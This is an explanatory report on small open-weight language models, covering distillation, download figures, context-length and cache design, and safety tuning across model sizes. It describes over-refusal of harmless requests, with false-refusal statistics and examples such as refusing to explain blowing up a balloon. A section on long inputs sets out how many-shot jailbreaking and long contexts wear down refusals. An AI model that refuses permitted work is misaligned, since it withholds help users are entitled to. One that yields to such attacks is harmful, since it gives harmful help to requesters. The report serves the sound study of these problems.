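A developer that already has a large model can use it to train smaller ones with less computation or to make them better. One way is to prune the large model, removing the parts that contribute least, such as whole layers or some of the units within each layer, and then train what remains to recover the lost accuracy. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 and 4 billion. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch, and training the family of three took 1.8 times less computation. The saving for the family is much smaller because the developer still has to train the largest model in full.

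The other way is distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. A text shows the student only which token came next, but the teacher can supply a probability for every token that might have. After "The capital of Australia is", the text contains one continuation, but the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers are plausible and which are absurd. The student adjusts its weights to reduce

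−Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Storing a probability for every token would take enormous space, so for its Gemma 3 models Google sampled 256 tokens at each position and used only those.

Google tested the benefit of distillation in the previous generation by training two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each (Gemma 2 report, 2024). The version trained from scratch averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, while the version distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7. Model size and the amount of training text were the same, so the teacher is the obvious explanation for the difference.

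Distillation can also replace most of the compute-intensive later training that teaches a model to reason. Alibaba put only its largest dense and largest mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models through all four stages of this training and distilled the rest from them. It compared two ways of continuing to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from its teachers' written answers. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program scores the results, raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Further distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for them, raised the score from 55.0% to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. The figure for distillation excludes training the teacher, which a developer that wants a flagship model has to do anyway.

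DeepSeek got a similar result by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on answers written by its own much larger R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the same competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter model. A company can therefore add smaller models to its range without pretraining them, provided that someone else has published suitable ones.

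Small models made in these ways catch up with larger ones more on some tasks than on others. Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 2's 27-billion-parameter model. But on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, the smaller model scored 43.6% and the larger one 56.9%. The smaller model also answered fewer than half as many short factual questions correctly. Google changed the data and later training between the two generations, so the gain in mathematics can't be attributed to distillation alone.

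The two gpt-oss models differ in the same way. On AIME 2025 without tools, the smaller model scores 91.7% and the larger 92.5%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they score 71.5% and 80.1%, and OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on such knowledge-heavy tests to its size. The smaller model also scores 50.1% against 62.4% on a multiple-choice test in Yoruba, and 10.8% against 30.0% on the hardest health conversations. Since the two models do a fairly similar amount of computation per token, the results suggest that total parameters matter most for storing facts, but they don't prove it, because OpenAI also used far more compute to train the larger model.

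A small model can make up for some of this by looking things up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the gap between the two models shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.7 when they can use tools. A developer therefore gives up less by choosing a small model for programming or arithmetic than for medical advice or languages with little written text.

### The sizes people download

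The models that attract the most attention are usually far larger than the ones people download most. In its spring report on the models it hosts, Hugging Face (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as the most liked. By late May 2026, people had downloaded it 24.8 million times, compared with 108 million for Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a thousandth of its size. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), which covers releases from June and July, includes a 299-billion-parameter model with 807 likes and about 11,800 downloads. A 35-billion-parameter model in the same list had half as many likes but almost a hundred times as many downloads.

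Models below 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone account for 33.8%. The average size of downloaded models is rising, mostly because of the largest models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) covers the download history of 851,000 models of all kinds. Drawing on it, Hugging Face reports that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

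Small models lead in downloads partly because developers publish many more of them. Comparing only the most popular models of each size removes some of that effect. The medians below come from Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most-downloaded models in each size class, as of 23 May 2026.

| Parameters | Most-downloaded model | Its downloads | Median of the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 19 million |
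| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 207 million | 61 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152 million | 51 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68 million | 22 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22 million | 6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 38 million | 5 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million | 10 million |

Downloads are lowest for models with 50 to 250 billion parameters and higher for both smaller and larger ones. Models in that range have mostly been too large for a home computer, and a company that rents a server can often afford a better model.

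The main exception is gpt-oss-120b, which has six times the downloads of the next model in its class. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its class at the same age, and gpt-oss-120b still scored 20 on this measure after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron Super, which also has about 120 billion parameters, scored 11 after 60 days. Both fit on one 80 GB GPU when quantized to four bits, which may explain much of their success. Another possible reason is that both come from well-known American companies, while most large open-weight models are Chinese. The download figures can't separate these two explanations.

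Alibaba and DeepSeek have built their followings at opposite ends of the size range. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models below 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* describes a cycle that can sustain a broad model family, in which more developers adopt the models and build their own versions, which then attract more users. Small models are the cheapest way for a developer to start this cycle, since students and hobbyists can run and fine-tune them.

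However, download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a small model every time it runs a test can add thousands of downloads without anyone reading the output. A hosting company may download a large model once, keep its own copy and serve it to millions of people. The counts also leave out downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

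Download totals also depend heavily on what they include. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's downloads at 942 million from late 2023 to March 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion for six months of 2026. Growth may explain some of the difference, but Lambert and Brand also exclude several kinds of model, such as those that only turn text into numbers for search engines.

Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts, show almost the opposite pattern from downloads. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, both very large, produced up to 75.6% of the tokens from leading open-weight models there in June 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, rose from zero to 27.2% of those tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025, with no comparable rise in downloads. OpenRouter's figures have the opposite bias to download counts because they leave out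 every model that people run on their own machines. Lambert and Brand also had data only for the ten most-used models each month.

Neither source covers the small models that companies build into their own products. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, suggests that the most valuable open model may be a small one that sorts or extracts text millions of times inside an application. A company could download such a model once and use it for years, and the model's developer would probably never find out.

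## How do developers choose the context length?

On a long document, a model's record of earlier tokens can take up more memory than its weights. A developer that lengthens the context window therefore has to consider again how much memory users' computers have, and train the model to use the extra length.

Demand for long windows comes mainly from agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a guide to that model, explains that every tool result goes into the context, so a session with hundreds of commands fills far more of the window than a conversation does. Reasoning also takes up room, and DeepSeek V4's most thorough reasoning mode needs a window of at least 384,000 tokens.

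### The key-value cache

For each token it processes, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To work out what comes next, the layer compares a third list, the query of the newest token, with the keys of all the tokens so far. It converts the results into shares that add up to one and uses them to average the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software running the model stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache. Each layer does the whole operation several times in parallel, in units called heads, so the size of the cache is:

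bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

Qwen3-8B stores a key and a value for each token in every layer and key-value head. Qwen's configuration file lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Each token therefore needs 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes of memory. The weight files total 16.4 GB, according to Qwen's download page.

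| Tokens | Cache | Weights | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,768 | 4.8 GB | 16.4 GB | 21.2 GB |
| 131,072 | 19.3 GB | 16.4 GB | 35.7 GB |

Only the shorter input fits on a 24 GB gaming card. Quantising the weights to four bits would cut them to under 5 GB but leave the cache unchanged, so even at 32,768 tokens the cache would take about as much memory as the weights.

A long cache also slows the model down, because the machine has to read it for every token it generates. At 131,072 tokens, Qwen3-8B reads more than twice as much memory per token as at the start of a conversation. For a hosting company, the bigger problem is that users can share one copy of the weights but each needs a separate cache. Ten people with full windows would need 193 GB of cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) applies the same formula to Llama-3-70B and gets 328 GB for a single input of one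 million tokens, more than four 80 GB GPUs can hold.

### How developers lengthen a window

Developers do most pretraining on short stretches of text, partly because long documents are scarce. Long stretches also take more computation. In standard attention, a layer compares each token with every earlier one, so training on the same amount of text takes about 32 times as many comparisons in stretches of 131,072 tokens as in stretches of 4,096. Alibaba used stretches of 4,096 tokens for almost all of Qwen3's pretraining, then moved to 32,768 for a final stage of hundreds of billions of tokens, according to its technical report. Three-quarters of the text in that stage came in pieces of at least 16,384 tokens.

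A model trained on short text usually fails on longer text unless the developer also adjusts how it represents position. Most open-weight models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane, which it rotates by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the result depends on how far apart the tokens are. Pair number i turns by

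angle = position × base^(−2i/d)

where d is the head dimension. The first pair completes a turn about every six tokens. With a base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 128, the last pair takes about 54,000 tokens, so in a text of 4,096 tokens it gets through less than 8% of a turn. At 32,768 tokens it would get through 60%, and the model would have no experience of most of those angles.

One remedy is to raise the base, which slows the rotation. Alibaba raised it from 10,000 to one million for Qwen3's final stage. The last pair then takes about five million tokens to turn once, so at 32,768 tokens its angle stays well within the range the model learned earlier.

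YaRN (Peng and colleagues, 2023) can extend the context length of a model that has already been trained. Dividing every position by four would fit 131,072 tokens into the range of angles the model learned for 32,768, but it would also make neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN therefore leaves the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions unchanged, slows the slowest pairs by the full factor of four, and slows the rest by an intermediate amount. It also sharpens attention slightly to compensate for the larger number of tokens.

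Alibaba gives Qwen3-8B's context length as 32,768 tokens natively, which is the length it trained the model to handle, and 131,072 with YaRN, a method that rescales the model's position encodings. The configuration file leaves YaRN off, so people who run the model unchanged don't get the longer window. Alibaba advises turning it on only for long inputs, because common software applies the same rescaling to short texts, which may make the results worse.

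Other developers rescale and then train on long text, so the distinction between native and extended length isn't always clear. Google pretrained Gemma 3 on 32,000-token sequences and lengthened the window of its larger models to 128,000 tokens near the end of pretraining. Meta extended the window of Llama 3's largest model from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion tokens of text. Meta moved to each new length only after the model had recovered its scores on short tasks and could find a planted sentence anywhere in the current window. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to one million, so its full window counts as native.

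### Designs that shrink the cache

Reducing any factor in the cache formula saves memory. The oldest widely used method reduces the number of key-value heads. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. With 32 key-value heads, its cache would be four times as large, or 77 GB at 131,072 tokens. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), which compares several of these memory-saving designs, gives the size of the reduced cache as g/h of the original, where g is the number of key-value heads and h the number of query heads.

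DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short list of numbers per token and layer, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all heads. Kimi K3 uses a version of it in some layers. Storing the keys and values separately for each of K3's 96 heads would take more than 40 times as much memory. This makes the cache of stored numbers smaller, but it still grows in proportion to the input.

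#### Local windows

Developers can reduce the memory that long contexts need by limiting some layers to recent text. In Gemma 3, five layers out of six attend only to the last 1,024 tokens or fewer, and the sixth attends to the whole context. The local layers can discard older keys and values, so on long inputs the cache approaches a sixth of the size it would be with full attention in every layer. In Google's test of a 2-billion-parameter model at 32,000 tokens, the cache added 60% to the memory the model needed when every layer used full attention, but less than 15% with three local layers for each full one. Google found that the change barely affected how well the model predicted text on average, though that average is a poor measure of how well the model recalls one detail from far back.

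#### Linear attention

A linear attention layer stores a matrix of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives, instead of keeping a separate entry for each token. In the simplest version, the layer adds each new key and value to the matrix as an association, and a later query retrieves a mixture of the values stored for similar keys. If a contract gives one delivery date on page 2 and a different one on page 90, the model may get a blend of the two. The layers in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reduce this problem by first reading what the matrix already holds for a key and then writing only the correction. They also fade old content at rates the model learns. Because older text has undergone more fading, these layers also carry information about order, so K3 does not need RoPE.

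A fixed-size matrix can't store an unlimited number of facts without mixing them up. Each matrix in Moonshot's K3 has 128 rows, so it can hold at most 128 keys that don't interfere with each other at all. Moonshot therefore made 69 of K3's 93 layers linear and gave the other 24 full attention. According to SGLang's developers, K3's cache grows by about 27 KB per token on each GPU, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers used latent attention. The linear layers add a fixed 54 MB per request.

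The difference determines whether K3's window is practical on a single server. The eight-GPU Dell server that can hold the model has about 92 GB free on each GPU once the weights are loaded. If every GPU keeps its own copy of the cache, a million-token input takes 27 GB on each, so the server can handle at most three at once. At 105 KB per token, it couldn't handle even one. SGLang can also divide the cache among the GPUs, which makes room for more inputs. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot reports that the design makes K3 generate text up to 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi Linear, the smaller model on which Moonshot tried the design in 2025, used up to 75% less memory and generated text up to six times as fast.

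#### Compressed and sparse attention

DeepSeek compresses the cache by merging the entries for consecutive tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes two alternating kinds of layer. One merges every four tokens into a single entry, then uses only the entries that a lightweight scoring step rates most relevant to the current token. This selection, called sparse attention, saves computation but not storage, because an entry skipped for one token may be relevant to a later one. The other kind of layer merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 8,000 entries for a million tokens, few enough to use them all. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

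At a context length of one million tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro's key-value cache is 10% the size of its predecessor V3.2's and about 2% the size of the cache in a common design with eight key-value heads. V4-Pro also needs only 27% as much computation per generated token as V3.2. These are DeepSeek's own estimates, but anyone can check the cache sizes against the published design.

In September, DeepSeek reduced the cache's size further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that several layers of the new model share one cache, which uses four-bit numbers. The part of the cache that grows with the input takes up 890 bytes per token, a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash. The table compares the size of this part in five models at 131,072 tokens. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B come from *Minima-KV* (2026).

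| Model | Full attention in | Cache per token | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | every layer | 327,680 bytes | 42.9 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | every layer | 147,456 bytes | 19.3 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | one layer in four | 65,536 bytes | 8.6 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 layers | about 27,000 bytes | 3.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none (compressed and sparse) | 890 bytes | 0.12 GB |

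Large models no longer need large caches. K3 has more than 300 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but its cache is less than a fifth as large as Qwen3-8B's. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only about 0.9 GB to cache a million tokens, so memory now hardly limits the choice of context length for a model like this. Increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million also raises its computation for each new token by only a quarter.

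Reading the input still costs money, and an agent sends nearly the same long history at every step. Hosts save the cache between steps so they don't have to process that history again. Moonshot AI charges $3.00 per million input tokens for new text and $0.30 for cached text, and says that over 90% of input in coding work is cached. Sending half a million tokens of unchanged history at each of 100 steps would cost about $15 at the cached price and $150 at the full price.

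Linear attention makes this kind of saving harder. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the linear layers overwrite their state at every token, and that keeping a copy at every point where a later request might branch off would take too much memory. vLLM instead stores copies at selected points and duplicates one before continuing from it. A developer that chooses such a design therefore depends on others to adapt their software, though Moonshot itself wrote some of the code for vLLM.

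### Usable length and model size

A model that accepts 128,000 tokens won't necessarily find what it needs in them. RULER, a benchmark that Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, tests this with artificial tasks at fixed lengths, such as retrieving several planted facts, following a chain of variables, or finding the most frequent words. The researchers call a length "effective" if the model scores above 85.6%, which is what Llama 2 7B scored at 4,000 tokens. Google and Alibaba published these results for their tuned models in 2025:

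| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 95.1% | 90.6% |

Only the largest Qwen3 model meets the threshold at 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B already falls below it at 64,000 tokens, where it scores 82.1%, so its usable context length is close to its native length, and it handles the extra tokens that YaRN allows less reliably. The two companies ran their own tests, possibly with different prompts, so comparisons within a model family are more reliable than comparisons between families.

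Google gave the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters a window of 128,000 tokens, but gave the 1-billion-parameter model only 32,000. Memory only partly explains the difference. The smallest model has just four full-attention layers with one key-value head each, so going by its configuration file, a 128,000-token cache would take about 0.5 GB, compared with 2 GB for the weights at 16 bits. That is a lot of memory on a phone but little on a laptop. Google didn't give a reason. One may be that such a small model would probably have gained little from a longer window, since even the 4-billion-parameter model scores poorly at 32,000 tokens. Qwen3 follows the same pattern, with Alibaba listing 32,000 tokens for its two smallest models and 128,000 for those with 8 billion parameters or more.

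### What the million-token windows deliver

DeepSeek has published the most useful recent figures on how well a model uses a long context. MRCR, the test it used, hides eight very similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them. Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro stays above 0.82 out of 1 up to 256,000 tokens and falls to 0.59 at a million, its full window. The model still often gets the right passage at that length, but someone looking for a particular clause in a million tokens of contracts would have to check the answer.

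Part of the loss may come from how attention works. A head's attention weights on earlier tokens have to add up to one even when none of those tokens is relevant, and trained models tend to put the surplus on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a 15-billion-parameter model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token. Adding a gate that lets a head output nothing cut this to 4.8%. When the researchers extended the context window beyond the training length, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model.

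K3's full-attention layers have such gates, but nobody has published the same measurements for K3 at a million tokens. Rizwan and colleagues tried the mechanisms on four models of about a million parameters each. The share of attention on the first token changed independently of the model's preference for some positions over others, so fixing the first may not fix the second. Models that small can't show whether the same is true of K3, and the gate didn't have its known effect in them.

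Moonshot AI's own results give little information about K3's recall. On BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 90.4 with the full window and no other help, and 91.2 when the software condensed the history each time it reached 300,000 tokens. The long window evidently didn't confuse the model much, but it didn't beat a window less than a third as long with a good summary either. Its practical benefit on such tasks may be that an agent's developer doesn't have to write the summarising step.

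The launch table for K3 includes no long-context tests, although Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5* model card included two that ask questions about long documents, LongBench v2 (61.0) and AA-LCR (70.0). Laurent's consultancy report *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (September 2026) found no published score for K3 on LongBench, RULER or a test of finding a single fact planted in a long text.

There is even less evidence for the two large American models. Meta tested Muse Spark Open on a pair of Mac Studios by having it fix bugs in an iPhone app and edit video footage. Those are long jobs, but they don't show how accuracy changes as the context window fills. Mint reports that Amazon's evidence for Ergo consists mainly of coding benchmarks. A model can do well on those by searching a codebase and reading only the relevant files. A million tokens is best understood as the most either model will accept.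 Users who depend on recall at that length will have to measure it on their own documents.

Many developers probably settled on a context length of a million tokens because it is easy to advertise and because, once DeepSeek and Moonshot offered it, a rival with 256,000 would have looked behind, regardless of how well each model used the text. With the new attention designs, matching the figure takes little compute. Making the model equally accurate throughout the window is harder, and buyers can't see that accuracy on a specification sheet.

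### Refusals on long inputs

Long inputs can also weaken a model's safety tuning. A model picks up patterns from its input, so it can learn a new format from a few examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues at Anthropic showed that the same ability can override refusals when the input contains many examples of an assistant behaving harmfully. A handful of examples had little effect on the models they tested, but after hundreds the models often complied with harmful requests. The effect grew with the number of examples along a power law, as harmless learning from examples does. Further safety training raised the number of examples needed but didn't flatten the curve, so a long enough input could still override refusals.

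Meta encountered the problem when it extended Llama 3 to 128,000 tokens. In its July 2024 report, Meta wrote that long-context models are vulnerable unless the developer trains against it specifically. Meta added training examples in which the assistant responds safely even though the earlier text contains unsafe behaviour. It reported that this neutralised attacks with as many as 256 examples and hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. This result is more encouraging than Anthropic's but doesn't contradict it, because 256 examples may be too few to overcome Llama 3's new training.

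Later work found that long inputs can weaken a model's safety training even when they contain no harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested models with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that input length mattered more than how harmful the contents were. In *LongSafety* (2025), Lu and colleagues gave 16 models 1,543 tasks involving documents that averaged about 5,400 words, and most of the models responded safely less than 55% of the time. Models that did well on short requests didn't reliably do well on these longer tasks. Inputs of that length are common in office work, so a developer that tests refusals only on one-line questions can miss failures that its users will encounter.

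A longer context can make agents refuse harmful tasks more often or less often. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya et al., 2025) lengthened the context of several models before giving them harmful tasks that required tools. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate had dropped from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-4.1 nano's had risen from about 5% to about 40%. Models with windows of one to two million tokens also lost more than half of their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmful and harmless tasks. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore perform too poorly to do much damage. That protection is accidental, and it will shrink as developers improve performance at long context lengths, unless refusals improve too.

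The longest inputs in these tests fill a fifth of the context window that K3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo offer. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights are public. It also says the results show strong safeguards in the categories it measured, but its announcement doesn't give the length of the test inputs. A company that hosts the model can cap the length of requests or check long ones with a filter, but people who run the weights themselves choose their own limit.

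## How is safety tuning traded against usefulness at different sizes?

When a developer trains a model to refuse more harmful requests, the model usually refuses more harmless ones too. A developer can keep adjusting this balance in a model it hosts, but when it publishes weights, it has to choose one default for all copies of each size in the family.

### How developers teach a model to refuse

Some safety work happens before tuning. OpenAI filtered harmful text, especially text on hazardous biology, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. The weights therefore contain less of that knowledge, regardless of what the model is later tuned to refuse.

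The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests, pairs ordinary ones with answers and harmful ones with refusals, and trains the model to make those replies more probable. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes adding borderline prompts, which resemble harmful requests but should get a helpful answer. One asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend. Meta found that the quality of such examples mattered more than their number.

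In preference training, the developer supplies two replies to the same request and marks one as better. Meta used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(β × [log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives it. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how close the model must stay to the copy. The better reply is a refusal when the request is harmful and the helpful answer when it is borderline. Reinforcement learning doesn't need ready-made pairs, because a grader scores the model's own replies.

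OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason over a written policy, a method it calls deliberative alignment. As Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2024, the developer first gives a model a request and the relevant policy, and the model writes out reasoning that applies the policy. The developer keeps the good examples, deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on them, so the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that is given the policy.

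Meta has moved in a similar direction. According to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company used to teach refusals scenario by scenario, which worked but was hard to scale. Meta instead trained Muse Spark on general principles and the reasons for them, which it says the model's stronger reasoning made possible. A very small model would probably benefit less from this approach.

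All these steps change the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets their effects. The policy text, the example replies and the graders stay with the developer. A companion classifier is a second model that reads requests, replies or both and flags the harmful ones, without changing the main model's weights. Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to recognise 13 categories of hazard, plus the abuse of code tools. Anyone who wants its protection has to download it, run it beside the main model and decide what to do with flagged text.

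### Two error rates

Developers measure the balance with two numbers:

violation rate = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests tested

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests tested

Suppose a developer tests three versions of a model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. The figures are invented to illustrate a typical pattern.

| Safety data | Harmful requests answered | Violation rate | Harmless requests refused | False refusal rate |
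| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few refusals | 180 | 18% | 30 | 3% |
| Many refusals | 60 | 6% | 110 | 11% |
| Many refusals and many borderline answers | 70 | 7% | 40 | 4% |

Adding refusals to the training data prevents 120 more harmful replies but also blocks 80 harmless ones, because the model partly learns to react to words that are common in harmful requests. Adding borderline examples teaches it that the same words can appear in harmless requests, which restores most of the lost replies.

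The test exaggerates how often ordinary users would have harmless requests refused. If 1% of 100,000 real requests are harmful, moving from the first row to the second stops 120 harmful replies. It would also block 7,920 more harmless requests if they were all as tricky as the test prompts, or 396 if only one in 20 were that tricky and the model answered the rest.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses safe requests. For *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety replies were written. With a stock refusal at the start of each reply, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the safe questions in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous. It refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Moving the stock refusal to the end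 raised the figure to 60%, and leaving only the explanation raised it to 71%. When the explanation named the specific harmful act, the model answered 80%. No version complied with more than 6% of the requests in either of two harmful sets, and removing the stock refusal hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. A developer can therefore reduce false refusals considerably without using a larger model.

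### Meta's Llama 3 experiments

In 2024 Meta fine-tuned its 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on many mixes of safety and helpfulness data and plotted the rates of safety violations and false refusals for each mix. More safety data reduced violations but increased false refusals. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the 70B, and finding a mix that kept both rates low was harder for the 8B.

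Meta's explanation is that larger models are better at telling adversarial requests from borderline ones. A small model that misses the difference has to refuse more requests of both kinds to match a larger model's violation rate. A larger share of safety data also leaves a smaller share for helpful examples. Meta therefore used different mixes of safety and helpfulness data for different model sizes, in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

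Meta used internal prompts and acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the numbers. Larger models did not do better on every test. When Meta checked whether the models would run malicious code in a code interpreter, the 405B model complied with 10.4% of the malicious prompts and the 70B model with 3.8%.

### Does the size effect hold in other families?

Most comparisons of finished models find that size has no consistent effect on how often they refuse harmless requests. *FalseReject* (2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 harmless prompts that look harmful. Llama 3.2 1B answered 78% of them and Llama 3.1 405B only 56%, while the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters showed no steady trend. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which covers 16 models, also found that false refusals depended more on the choice of model than on its size. On a task about offensive language,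 Qwen1.5-32B wrongly refused 17.3% of the time, but Qwen2.5-32B almost never did.

*aiXamine* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. On average across its four tests of false refusal, Llama 3.2 3B scored 93.8 and the 1B model 81.9, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 89.5 and the 7B model 83.3. But these are only two pairs, and most of the gap between the Llama models comes from a single test. On XSTest they scored the same. The 3B model also scored higher than the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

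Models of nearly the same size can behave very differently. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
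| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Every developer has to trade safety against usefulness when tuning a model, but some tune much better than others. Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas describe the Qwen family as permissive and more tolerant of harm, yet here Qwen2.5 7B beats Llama 3 8B on both. The harm scores in the right-hand column are less reliable, because the ratings from the two judge models matched well on refusals but much less on harm.

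The audit also found that the rate of false refusals varies with the group a prompt mentions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos.

None of these comparisons contradicts Meta's finding. Meta gave its small model extra safety data to make up for its size, so tests of the finished models measure only the difference that remains after that correction. A fair test applies the same training recipe to several sizes, as two of the studies did. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trained models to reflect on whether a request is harmful before answering, and in the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families the larger models had fewer false refusals after this training.

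*FalseReject* also includes an experiment in which each base model was fine-tuned on the same 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 careful answers to borderline prompts.

| Base model | Harmless prompts answered, general data only | With borderline answers added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.4% | 97.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 98.8% |

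Before training on borderline examples, the larger models handled borderline requests worse than the smaller ones, and afterwards they handled them slightly better. They also handled harmful requests a little more safely. This fits Meta's explanation, since the larger models gained more from the examples that teach models to tell borderline requests from harmful ones. With good borderline data, however, the gap between larger and smaller models is only two to four percentage points.

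Size seems to matter more at the bottom of the range. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often Qwen3 models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. With the reasoning mode off, the rate was 47% for the 0.6B model but below 20% for the 4B and 8B. They ran the two larger models in a four-bit format and the two smaller ones at 16 bits, so size may not explain the whole difference. Larger size gave little protection against disguised requests. Under the most effective of 20 ways of rewording them, every Qwen3 model complied more than 92% of the time.

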